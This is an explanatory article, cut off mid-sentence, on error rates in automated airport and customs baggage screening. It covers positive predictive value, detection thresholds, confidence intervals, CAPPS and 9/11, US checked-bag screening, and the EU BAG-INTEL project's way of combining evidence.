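# False positives and false negatives in automated baggage selection, and what screeners are told about them

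## How a baggage-selection system can be wrong

Automated baggage selection uses software to decide which bags at an airport or border a person should look at again or open. Airport security services use it to look for explosives, weapons and other prohibited items, and customs services use it to look for contraband. The software analyses an X-ray image or three-dimensional scan of the bag. It can flag a harmless bag, which is called a false positive or false alarm, or fail to flag a prohibited item, which is called a false negative or miss. Designers can reduce either error, but this usually increases the other. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied false alarms in checked baggage and described screening as "always a trade-off between false alarms and missed detections".

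### From the scanner to the inspection room

*Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes how explosive detection systems (EDS) screen checked bags at US airports. A conveyor carries each bag through a computed tomography scanner, the type of machine hospitals use to make cross-sectional images of the body. A program searches the images for objects that resemble a threat and raises an alarm if it finds one. Bags without an alarm go straight to the aircraft. If there is an alarm, a security employee called a screener examines the images on a workstation and may overrule the program, clearing the bag without opening it. This step is known as on-screen alarm resolution. Any bag the screener does not clear goes to an inspection room, where staff test it for traces of explosives or open it. If they cannot clear it either, a bomb disposal team takes over.

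The machine's error rates differ from those of the whole screening process, because some bags skip the image check and screeners make errors of their own. If the conveyor system loses track of a bag, for example, the bag goes directly to the inspection room. The National Academies include such bags in the overall false alarm rate but treat them as a separate population, because a better detection program would not reduce their number. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* models a bag's route as a chain of branch points and separates false alarms caused by the machine from those caused by a screener mistaking a harmless substance for a threat.

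Cabin baggage is screened in a different order. In most countries, an alarm from an explosives detection system automatically sends the bag to a manual search, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre for aviation security. In other countries, the screener sees a red frame around the suspicious area and decides whether to clear it. At the image check, a screener either clears or rejects a bag. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the screener has recognised a prohibited object. A newer arrangement, called "image-on-alarm-only" mode, shows screeners only the images the system has flagged. The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority reports preliminary tests of this mode in *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026).

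### Four outcomes and a worked example

Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a customs hall and 100 of them hold contraband. The selection system flags 90% of the bags with contraband and 5% of the rest. Every bag falls into one of four groups.

| | Bag with contraband | Harmless bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (hits) | 4,995 (false positives) | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 94,905 (correct rejections) | 94,915 |
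| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The hit rate is the share of bags with a prohibited item that the system flags, here 90 of 100. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it flags, here 4,995 of 99,900. Both rates describe bags whose contents are already known, but a customs officer or screener knows only that the system has flagged the bag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged bags that contain a prohibited item, here 90 of 5,085, or about 1.8%. Customs officers who opened every flagged bag would open 56 or 57 for each one that contained a prohibited item.

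A false alarm rate of 5% means that 5% of harmless bags set off an alarm, not that 5% of alarms are false. In this example, about 98% of alarms are false, because there are nearly a thousand harmless bags for every bag with contraband, and 5% of that many bags far exceeds the number of correct alarms. Martz and Crawford note that because most alarms are false, people in the industry often use "probability of false alarm" to mean the probability of any alarm.

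Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table. Let H be the hit rate, F the false alarm rate and p the base rate, which is the share of all bags that contain a prohibited item. Then

PPV = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p)).

With H = 0.9, F = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the numerator is 0.0009 and the denominator is 0.05085. The rule is perhaps easier to follow in odds. Before the scan, the odds that a bag holds contraband are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by H/F, which is 18, giving odds of 18 to 999, or roughly 1 to 56. The flag makes contraband about eighteen times as likely, but the chance is still small because it was very small before the scan.

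By the same formula, raising the hit rate to 100% would lift the PPV only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with the hit rate unchanged, would lift it to 8.3%. If 1% of bags held contraband instead of 0.1%, about 15% of the bags flagged by the same machine, with its original error rates, would contain it. The PPV therefore depends on both the machine and the traffic, so a figure from one airport or test does not carry over to another.

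Accuracy, the share of all bags that the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when contraband is rare, because almost all of the figure comes from harmless bags. The system in the example gets 94,995 of 100,000 bags right, an accuracy of 95%. A system that flagged nothing would get 99,900 right, an accuracy of 99.9%, but would find no contraband.

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of prohibited items into the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise lack feedback on their performance. CASRA estimates that even with these images and with covert tests, real or simulated explosives appear in only one or two of every hundred images. Planted items also make it possible to count how many of them are missed. Misses of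 real items can't be counted if nobody opens the unflagged bags, and the table above shows ten misses only because the example fixes the contents of every bag in advance.

Another limitation of the four outcomes is that they classify whole bags, not places within them. A system may sound an alarm at a hairdryer in a suitcase that has an explosive elsewhere, an error called a miscue. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection*, an assessment of the scanners that US airports had begun to install in the late 1990s, found that certification tests counted miscues as successful detections. A miscue may not matter much if staff search the whole bag, but if a screener looks only at the marked object, sees that it is harmless and clears the bag, the explosive is missed.

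### Why the threshold trades one error for the other

A selection system usually bases its yes-or-no answer on a number. The National Academies' *Threat-Decision Paradigm* describes, in general terms, combining everything the equipment measures about a bag into a single value. Harmless bags would produce one spread of values and bags with explosives another. The spreads overlap, partly because measurements fluctuate and machines drift, and partly because people pack such different things. The operator or manufacturer sets a threshold, and the system flags bags that score above it. Wherever the threshold lies within the overlap, the system will flag some harmless bags and miss some that contain a prohibited item.

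With a lower threshold, the system catches more prohibited items but also flags more harmless bags, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together. Neither means much alone, since a system that flagged every bag would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

To compare systems fairly, one needs a measure of how well they separate the two kinds of bag, whatever the threshold. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, offers sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

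d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If the scores of both kinds of bag follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks. In the worked example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.93. With d′ held at that value, one can calculate how moving the threshold changes the results for the same 100,000 bags.

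| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Contraband found | Contraband missed | Harmless bags flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 73 | 27 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 98% | 98 | 2 | 19,980 | 0.5% |

As the false alarm rate rises, each additional find requires selecting more harmless bags. Going from a false alarm rate of 1% to one of 5% yields 17 more finds but selects about 4,000 more harmless bags, or some 235 per find. The next eight finds require almost 15,000 more, or nearly 1,900 each. Whether the extra finds justify the extra false alarms depends on how serious a miss would be. A bomb on an aircraft would justify a very different threshold from undeclared cigarettes in a suitcase. The National Academies report that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gives priority to detection and accepts a high level of false alarms as a result.

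Published figures for cabin baggage show the same pattern. In an experiment with airport screeners, CASRA simulated three explosives detection systems, two that checked every bag and one that checked only a quarter of them. Of the two that checked every bag, one had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, similar to the equipment then in use, and the other had rates of 60% and 5%. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are effectively the same machine at two thresholds. Their PPVs in the experiment were 0.3 and 0.5, far higher than any airport would see, because roughly 8% of the images must have contained explosives to produce those values. At a base rate of 1%, the PPVs would be about 4% and 11%. CASRA added that some newer systems combined hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%, which is a gain in sensitivity and not just a change of threshold.

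Screeners also have a decision threshold, and instructions can move it. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave 31 certified screeners 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. For two blocks of images the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint, and for two others they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded from the analysis ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the remaining 21, the hit rate for items they knew from training rose from 79% to 90% under the stricter rule, and the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. The average time to correctly clear a bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often the screeners looked at the prohibited item,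 which suggests that the instruction changed their decisions more than their search.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in d′. If the measure were truly independent of the threshold, it should have stayed the same, yet it fell from 2.25 to 2.01. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, so the evidence for them spreads more widely than the evidence for harmless bags, and the assumption of equal widths fails. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second measure, d_a, which allows for unequal widths:

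d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

The parameter s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for bags with contraband. With s at 0.6, d_a was nearly the same under the two instructions (2.03 and 2.08). The table of thresholds above assumes equal widths, so it may overstate how much contraband the machine finds at its loosest setting. If s is 0.6 instead, a machine with a false alarm rate of 20% would find 96 of the 100 bags with contraband, not 98.

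The trade-off between the two errors holds for a given amount of information about the bag, but more information can reduce both. The National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches for the Reduction of False Alarms* (2013) gives an example in which one scan has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm probability of 0.2. If the bag is scanned twice and flagged when either scan gives an alarm, detection rises to 0.99, but false alarms rise to 0.36. If both scans must give an alarm, false alarms fall to 0.04, but detection falls to 0.81. Requiring at least three alarms from five scans improves both, raising detection to 0.991 and lowering false alarms to 0.058. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that the scans err independently. If a jar of face cream triggers an alarm because of what it is made of, it will probably do so on all five scans.

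### Three meanings of "margin of error"

People use "margin of error" for three different quantities, and a sentence like "the machine is right nine times in ten" doesn't show which one the speaker means.

The statement that a baggage-selection system can be wrong may refer to its **long-run error rates**, meaning its hit rate and false alarm rate over many bags. Combined with a base rate, these give the average chance that an alarm is correct, and they support a general rule such as "search every flagged bag". They don't distinguish one flagged bag from another. They also depend on which bags were used to measure them. *Bulk Explosives Detection* found that false alarm rates at airports ran well above the certification standard, and suggested that this may be because the test bags lacked many of the foods and liquids that passengers pack. An overall rate can also hide worse performance in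 some categories. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set the thresholds of two camera-based detectors to catch at least 95% of images with fire or smoke. Both met the target overall, but each caught only about 91 to 92% of the images that showed smoke alone.

A second quantity is the **statistical uncertainty of those rates**. Nobody knows the true hit rate of a system; a laboratory estimates it from a limited number of test bags. Suppose that a system flags 45 of 50 bags with a prohibited item. The observed rate is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse system could easily have produced the same score. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

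(h + z²/2n ± z × √(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where h is the observed rate, n the number of test bags and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives a range of about 79% to 96%. With 450 hits in 500 bags the range would shrink to between 87% and 92%.

Lukow and Weatherall (2022), in *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation*, prefer a one-sided statement that gives only a minimum hit rate, because the danger is overstating what a detector can do. By their method, 45 hits in 50 trials support a hit rate of at least 80% with 90% confidence, while 18 hits in 20 support only "at least 75%". Three hits in three trials do not establish even a 50% hit rate at that confidence level, because a detector that found half of all targets would hit all three one time in eight. The method also assumes that trials are independent. The National Academies list certification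 results based on 600 detection trials but only 150 threat bags, and repeated runs of one bag provide less information than the same number of runs with different bags.

This uncertainty matters more to the regulator or the buyer than to the screener. In the customs example, a true hit rate anywhere between 79% and 96% would leave the PPV between about 1.6% and 1.9%, so a flag would mean much the same, but the number of misses could be anywhere from 4 to 21. A screener can use the interval to judge how far to trust the machine when it does not flag a bag.

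Finally, "margin of error" may mean **the system's confidence about one bag**. Of the three meanings, only this one can distinguish between two flagged bags, so only this one could help a screener decide which deserves the longer look. But a score between 0 and 1 is often not a probability, even though it looks like one. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how image detectors cope with unfamiliar data, calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to the review, calibration often breaks down when the images differ from the detector's training images. Sandireddy's two fire detectors illustrate how little a raw score may mean. With the same threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

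Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the base rate changes. Developers might calibrate a detector on a test set in which half the bags hold contraband. On that set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a bag holds contraband. In a customs hall where one bag in 1,000 holds contraband, the odds before the scan are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An officer who read the 0.9 as a 90% chance would overestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

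## Checked baggage in the United States

### CAPPS and the attacks of 11 September 2001

Until 1998, US airports screened all passengers in the same way. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated aviation security, required US airlines to adopt the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which chose passengers for extra checks. CAPPS scored each passenger on limited ticket information, using secret criteria, and selected those who might pose a threat. It also selected some passengers at random. According to INFORMS's *Making Skies Safer* (2008), a survey of mathematical research on passenger screening, the designers of CAPPS wanted to remove human bias from the selection.

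Selection affected only a passenger's checked bags. The airline either screened them for explosives or kept them off the aircraft until the passenger had boarded, since a bomber who planned to survive would not board. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a staff statement from the 9/11 Commission, explains that the FAA considered a non-suicide bombing the most serious risk to domestic flights. Selectees and their cabin bags got no extra search at the checkpoint, partly because officials believed that the checkpoints were working. Many airports did not have enough machines to screen all the selectees' checked bags.

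On 11 September 2001, ten of the nineteen hijackers were selectees, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes* to its final report. The scoring criteria can account for at most seven of them. Mohamed Atta appears to have been selected at random, and an airline representative selected two others at the check-in counter because one had no photo identification and both seemed suspicious, according to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*.

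| Flight | Hijackers | Selected | What staff did with the selectees' checked bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4 | Scanned two men's bags and held one man's until he boarded; the fourth had none |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 | Held two men's bags until they boarded; the other three had none |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | Scanned his bag and loaded it |

CAPPS selected ten of the nineteen hijackers, or 53%, but nobody can tell whether that was better than chance without knowing how many ordinary passengers it selected that morning. Selecting all nineteen would have changed little, because selection led only to a check for bombs in checked baggage, and the plot did not involve checked baggage. The commission's staff concluded that CAPPS provided no defence against the hijackers' weapons and tactics.

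### The order to scan every bag

Before the September 11 attacks, only a small fraction of checked bags were screened for explosives. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which became law on 19 November 2001, created the TSA and required every checked bag to be screened for explosives by 31 December 2002, regardless of the passenger. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013), a study of the false alarms that followed, notes that the TSA concentrated on buying and installing certified scanners quickly.

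Thirteen months was very little time to equip 429 airports. Butler and Poole calculated in *Re-Thinking Checked-Baggage Screening* (2002) that the TSA would need more than 6,000 scanners to meet the requirement with scanners alone, at a cost of $12 billion, half for the machines and half for rebuilding airports. The act allowed other methods where no scanner was available, and the TSA chose trace detectors. Staff wipe a bag with a swab, and the detector heats the swab and tests the vapour for explosives. This took an average of 47 seconds per bag if staff wiped only the outside, and two minutes or more if they opened it.

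Butler and Poole wrote for the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours limited government, and wanted Congress to postpone the deadline by two years. They proposed sorting passengers into risk groups and using the slow, expensive CT scanners mainly for the riskiest group and for bags that a faster machine had found questionable. Airports such as Heathrow and Manchester already put all bags through automated X-ray machines first. Butler and Poole acknowledged that these machines were less accurate than CT scanners, but they handled 1,200 to 1,500 bags an hour, against 150 to 200 for a CT scanner in everyday use.

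The argument for scanning all bags is that a profile can clear someone who poses a threat. On United 175, for example, CAPPS selected none of the five hijackers. The main argument against is cost. INFORMS cites an analysis by Virta and colleagues, who found that extending scans from selectees' bags to all bags bought much less additional security per dollar. A later model by Jacobson and colleagues included deterrence, which made the value of the mandate depend on how far it reduced the underlying threat. That reduction is very hard to measure, so the models could not establish whether scanning all bags was worth the cost.

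The TSA spent $100 million on a successor to CAPPS before dropping it in 2004 over privacy concerns. More recent disagreement concerns cabin bags. In *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security*, Jacobson (2026) objects to the TSA's plan to install CT scanners at every checkpoint. He helped design TSA PreCheck, which gives faster screening to passengers who volunteer for a background check, and he considers it wasteful to use scanners costing up to $800,000 each on these passengers' bags.

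### From the scan to the inspection room

Inside a CT scanner, an X-ray tube and detectors circle the bag about twice a second to measure how much radiation passes through it from each angle. A computer turns these measurements into cross-sections that show how strongly each part of the bag absorbs X-rays, which is closely related to its density. Some scanners measure absorption at two X-ray energies, so they can also estimate atomic number, a clue to what an object is made of.

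The automated threat recognition software then divides the image into separate objects, estimates the properties of each and compares them with the ranges the TSA has set for explosives. The scanner can only find objects that resemble explosives in the properties it measures and, as the National Research Council points out, cannot detect explosives as such.

During on-screen alarm resolution, the screener follows a confidential protocol to judge each object the software has marked. The bag can go to the aircraft only if the screener clears all of them. Some newer systems for cabin baggage leave out on-screen alarm resolution.

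Any other bag goes on to the trace test or manual search in the inspection room. Closed-circuit television records these inspections, and officers leave a notice inside each bag they examine (TSA, 2008). If someone later complains, the recording can show whether anyone searched the bag, and who. At that time, more than half of US passengers flew from airports with such automated "in-line" systems. Elsewhere, staff loaded bags into stand-alone machines by hand.

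Certification tests cover only the scanner and its software. Martz and Crawford note that the tests do not cover the people who examine the images or inspect the bags. A certified hit rate or false alarm rate therefore applies only to the first stage of screening.

### Published false alarm rates

The best-known public figure dates from 2002, when Butler and Poole put the false alarm rate of CT scanners at nearly 30%, and at up to 50% in some locations. They counted a bag as a false alarm if it contained an item that was suspicious or that the operator could not identify, because staff eventually cleared virtually all such bags. The figure may therefore reflect some operator uncertainty as well as machine errors. It also comes from critics arguing against the mandate.

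They multiplied the 30% by a projected 1.5 billion checked bags a year to get 450 million rejected bags, or more than 1.2 million a day. The projection seems to have been much too high. According to *Luggage screening standards prove their value* (2013), US airports scanned around a million checked bags a day. At that volume, a 30% false alarm rate would still leave staff with about 300,000 false alarms a day to deal with.

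Later official sources are less specific. The TSA sets a maximum false alarm rate for certification but does not publish it. In the *Introduction* to its 2013 study, the National Research Council committee calls the level of false alarms high but gives no number. It heard estimates from the TSA, the Department of Homeland Security, airport operators and manufacturers, but found no hard data for the entire system. CASRA used a 20% false alarm rate in its experiment to represent equipment in service, but that was for cabin baggage. The 30% figure is best read as describing the early scanners, since manufacturers have had two decades to improve them.

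### The National Research Council's study

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study because false alarms were expensive. The TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year. Most of this money paid for staff time, and the rest paid for secure inspection rooms and the equipment that moves bags to them and then back to the right flight. The committee met four times in 2008 and 2009 and watched screening at San Francisco International Airport.

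The TSA prioritizes detection, which leads to many false alarms because no scanner measures density exactly and flaws in the image add further error. To catch explosives despite these errors, the software must flag a wider range of values, so it also flags more ordinary belongings. The TSA knew from the start that false alarm rates could be much higher at airports than in certification tests, but it considered screening every bag more important.

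The machine raises a false alarm when a harmless substance resembles an explosive, or when the software merges several neighbouring items into one object that meets the alarm criteria. Earlier studies of screening operations had identified cosmetics such as creams, gels and powders as one source of false alarms. A screener who checks the image may then make the same mistake. For most harmless bags that reach the inspection room, both the software and the screener have failed to recognise the contents as harmless. The rest skip the image check because the scanner could not analyse them, for example because they lay badly on the belt.

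The committee could not calculate how much each cause contributed. The scanners recorded plenty of data, but nobody collected or analysed it comprehensively, and the records did not separate hardware faults and poor images from recognition software errors. With better data, analysts could use the National Research Council's model of branch points to calculate how many bags reach the end of each route, by multiplying the shares that take each branch.

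In a hypothetical example, 10,000 harmless bags enter the system. The scanner cannot judge 2% of them and raises an alarm for 20% of the rest. Screeners clear 70% of the alarms on screen, and the inspection room clears all but one bag in a thousand.

| Stage | Bags arriving | Cleared for the aircraft | Sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and software | 10,000 | 7,840 | 1,960 to a screener, 200 straight to inspection |
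| On-screen alarm resolution | 1,960 | 1,372 | 588 to inspection |
| Inspection room | 788 | 787 | 1 to bomb disposal |

If better software halved the scanner's false alarm rate to 10%, the number of bags sent to the inspection room would fall by only 37%, from 788 to 494, because the 200 bags that the scanner cannot judge would still go there.

The same multiplication applies to bags with explosives. If the scanner flags 95% of those it can analyze, screeners refuse to clear 96% of the flagged ones, and inspectors find 99% of what reaches them, the chain catches 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 90%. The later stages remove false alarms, but they can also clear bags that do contain explosives, and they cannot recover a bag that the scanner has already passed.

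The rates for later stages have to come from bags that have already set off an alarm. A screener might clear 90% of ordinary harmless bags but a much smaller share of the harmless bags that the software has flagged. Both use the same image, so an object that the software mistakes for an explosive may well look like one to the screener too.

The committee also worried that resolving so many false alarms kept staff from other work that might detect or deter an attack. Screeners may also come to expect a harmless cause for every alarm and so become less likely to identify a real threat, much as people ignore true alarms after many false ones in the cry-wolf effect. The committee wrote only that "some studies suggest" this. The two studies it cited were about why people miss rare targets in visual searches, which is a related but different problem. One of them, by Fleck and Mitroff, is titled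 *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, so the evidence was less one-sided than the warning implied.

### Scanning the same bag more than once

The committee's proposal to scan each bag several times, and flag it only if enough of the scans raise an alarm, needs no new type of scanner. If p is the probability of an alarm on one scan, and the scans are independent, the probability of at least two alarms in three scans is

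3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The first term covers the three ways of getting exactly two alarms, and the second covers three alarms. Suppose a hypothetical scanner has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 20%. For a bag with explosives, p is 0.95, and the formula gives a hit rate of 99.3%. For a harmless bag, p is 0.2, and the formula gives a false alarm rate of 10.4%, just over half the rate for a single scan. Both rates improve because a single scan is right more often than wrong about either kind of bag, so the majority usually corrects an occasional error.

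A bag would need a third scan only if the first two disagreed, because two matching results would settle the outcome. The first two would disagree for 32% of harmless bags (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the average harmless bag would need 2.32 scans, which would still more than double the scanners' work. The National Research Council acknowledged that rescanning would take time and require extra conveyors and tracking, and that fewer false alarms would have to make up for the expense.

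The assumption that repeated scans are independent is a more serious problem. An item that sets off an alarm because of its density or atomic number has the same density and atomic number on every pass. The committee considered the assumption reasonable because neither the machine nor the operator would recognise the bag, and because bumps on the conveyor would shift it a little between scans. But shifting the bag helps only with errors that change from scan to scan, such as random measurement fluctuations, or neighbouring objects that the software merges in one position but separates in another.

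A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose 15% of harmless bags contain something that sets off every scan, and the other 85% cause false alarms at random, just often enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at 20% per scan. Suppose also that the scanner misses the same 3% of bags with explosives every time, and its other misses are random.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
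|---|---|---|
| One scan | 95% | 20% |
| Two alarms in three, all errors independent | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| Two alarms in three, most errors repeated | 96.9% | 15.8% |
| Two alarms in three, all errors repeated | 95% | 20% |

If most errors repeat when a bag is scanned again, rescanning removes about four false alarms per hundred harmless bags instead of nearly ten. Finding out which row is closest to a real scanner requires putting the same bags through it repeatedly and counting how often the results agree.

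A second test adds more information when it measures a different property from the first. The committee discussed X-ray diffraction, which measures the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and mass spectrometry, a form of chemical analysis. A harmless item with the same density as an explosive would usually give a different result on these tests. Martz and Crawford report that General Electric's X-ray diffraction scanners had been certified but were too slow for airports to use. The trace test already used in the inspection room is independent of the X-ray image because it looks for chemical residue.

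### Examining US-bound bags during the flight

Some checked bags bound for the United States are now examined again while the aircraft is in the air. Passengers connecting from international flights have traditionally had to collect their bags at the first US airport, take them through customs and check them in again. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the bags had to remain available for inspection by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). On some routes the bags also went through a second security scan.

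Under the International Remote Baggage Screening programme, the departure airport sends CT X-ray images of the bags to the United States. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's project page, *International Remote Baggage Screening*, CBP and TSA officers review the images before the passengers arrive. If the officers have no concerns about a bag, airport staff transfer it directly to the next flight.

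Passenger Terminal Today's *US CBP implements new baggage screening process* (2025) reported the start of the programme in April 2025. Flights from Seoul to Atlanta joined that August. In January 2026, Seoul's Incheon airport opened the first fully automated link with the US border authorities, according to AviationPros' *Incheon Launches First Cross-Border Remote Baggage Screening System with U.S. Customs* (2026). By August, PNNL (2026) listed routes from London Heathrow to Atlanta and from Seoul to Atlanta, Detroit and Minneapolis–St Paul. AirlineGeeks' *CBP Expands ‘Remote’ Baggage Screening at JFK* reports that CBP has also added Qatar Airways flights from Doha to New York.

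If an officer selects a bag for inspection, the passenger has to reclaim it at the first US airport instead of having it sent straight to the next flight. Customs officers can then examine it in person. A passenger with a harmless bag loses the time the programme would have saved. National Law Review quotes Delta Air Lines estimates of about 25 minutes on a typical journey and up to 45 for passengers who can also skip a second security check.

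Officers who examine the images during the flight may find contraband or keep a dangerous bag off the connecting flight, but only screening at the departure airport can keep a bomb off the first flight. On routes where bags used to go through a second scanner, the new procedure replaces a separate measurement with another look at the first image. The officers may notice something the foreign screeners missed, especially as customs officers are also looking for different things, but they cannot correct an error in the scan itself, as a second scanner sometimes could. PNNL gives no figures for how many bags the officers select or how many of those turn out to be harmless, so the error rates of the old and new procedures cannot be compared.

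## Choosing suitcases for customs to open: the BAG-INTEL project

BAG-INTEL was a European Union research project to help customs officers choose which arriving suitcases to open. It began in September 2023 and was due to end in August 2026. The Danish company Legind Technologies led 24 partners from eight countries, including five national customs or tax authorities and the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection.

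Unlike airport security, customs officers check bags after the flight, for drugs, tobacco, undeclared currency, endangered species and other contraband. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, BAG-INTEL's report to the EU research database CORDIS, says officers rely mainly on their own experience, travellers' behaviour and the appearance of their luggage. They may scan every bag from flights they consider risky before it reaches the carousel. Martel, a Swiss consultancy that handled the project's communications, described the main difficulty as finding a suspicious bag again after its owner has picked it up.

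### The parts of the system

BAG-INTEL's designers wanted to assess every bag on its way from the aircraft to the carousel. Martel's *Entering the border management domain through participation in BAG-INTEL* lists four sources of evidence:

- The first is outside data, such as police databases and the passenger name record, which is the booking information an airline holds. An illogical route or a link to drug crime would raise the risk.
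- An X-ray or CT scanner with recognition software looks for contraband in the image. Smiths Detection planned to combine two methods for narcotics, according to Security World Market: estimating what a substance is made of, as explosives scanners do, and recognising shapes with a neural network.
- A customs officer looks at the image and may notice something the software has not flagged.
- At some airports, a sniffer dog checks the bags before they enter the scanner.

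The system combines the evidence into one risk level, which determines whether officers should open the bag. Cameras photograph the outside of each suitcase near the scanner and again at the customs exit, so the system can recognise a flagged bag without a physical tag. The project also built a "digital twin", a computer model of an arrivals area that shows managers how travellers and bags move through the area.

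The partners chose three airports of different sizes for trials. *Bag-Intel prepares for third project at Madrid-Barajas Airport* (Bielby, 2024) reports that Billund in Denmark was to have the full system with a dog track, and Thessaloniki in Greece was to have it without one. Staff at Thessaloniki would also scan each bag's paper label to add information such as the departure airport. The partners were still discussing whether to use actors or real passengers in Madrid.

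The choice between actors and real passengers determines which errors a trial can measure. If actors carry bags that the organisers have packed, the organisers can count the misses, but the bags may not look much like ordinary holiday luggage, so the false alarm rate could be unrealistic. With real passengers, the false alarm rate is realistic, but the organisers can't count the misses unless officers also open unflagged bags.

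### Combining a tip-off, a dog and a scan

*Risk-based Customs' Intrusive Inspection Decision Making* (Eid, 2025) presents the algorithm that combines evidence from three indicators (outside intelligence, the sniffer dog and the scan). The algorithm is designed to assess the risk of missing a bag that contains illegal goods and the risk of opening a clean one. It covers narcotics, tobacco, banknotes, gold and polymers. It contains no AI and processes only numbers, not personal data. The intelligence indicator may still depend on personal data, because another part of BAG-INTEL analyses booking and police records.

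Eid combines probability with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which turns expert opinions into numerical weights. Experts compare the indicators in pairs, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). In a hypothetical example, customs officers judge the dog three times as important as intelligence, the scan twice as important as the dog, and the scan five times as important as intelligence. Each row below shows how one indicator compares with the others.

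| | Intelligence | Dog | Scan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.11 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| Scan | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |

To get the weights, one multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root and divides by the sum of the three cube roots. For the scan, the cube root of 5 × 2 × 1 is 2.15. The other two cube roots are 1.14 and 0.41, so the scan's weight is 2.15 / 3.70, or 0.58.

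The officers have contradicted themselves slightly. If the dog is three times as important as intelligence and the scan twice as important as the dog, the scan should be six times as important as intelligence, not five. AHP measures such contradictions with a consistency ratio:

CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI.

Here n is the number of indicators and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals n if the comparisons agree perfectly. RI is the average value of the expression in square brackets for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 when n is 3. In the example λ is 3.004, so the ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. A low ratio means only that the officers' comparisons are consistent, and they could still be wrong.

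A simple AHP score adds up the weights of the indicators that flagged a bag. A bag flagged by the dog and the scan would score 0.31 + 0.58, or 0.89.

Probability theory combines the same evidence differently, using each indicator's error rates. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 holds contraband, and that intelligence flags 30% of bags with contraband and 3% of harmless ones, the dog 80% and 4%, and the scan 90% and 5%. As in the first section, each flag multiplies the odds of contraband by H/F. An indicator that does not flag the bag multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). A reaction from the dog makes the odds 20 times as high, and no reaction cuts them to about a fifth.

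The table applies both methods to 100,000 bags. The counts are averages.

| Flagged by | AHP score | Probability of contraband | Bags with contraband | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 78% | 21.6 | 6 |
| Dog and scan | 0.89 | 21% | 50.4 | 194 |
| Intelligence and scan | 0.69 | 3.6% | 5.4 | 144 |
| Scan only | 0.58 | 0.27% | 12.6 | 4,651 |
| Intelligence and dog | 0.42 | 2.1% | 2.4 | 114 |
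| Dog only | 0.31 | 0.15% | 5.6 | 3,682 |
| Intelligence only | 0.11 | 0.02% | 0.6 | 2,733 |
| None | 0 | 0.002% | 1.4 | 88,376 |

The two methods differ on which bag to open first. A bag flagged only by the scan gets a higher AHP score than one flagged by intelligence and the dog, though it is about one-eighth as likely to hold contraband. The score also doesn't show how large the risk is, since a bag that scores 0.58 has about a 0.25% chance of holding contraband.

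Adding up points is not the mistake here. Points would put the bags in the right order if each weight were proportional to

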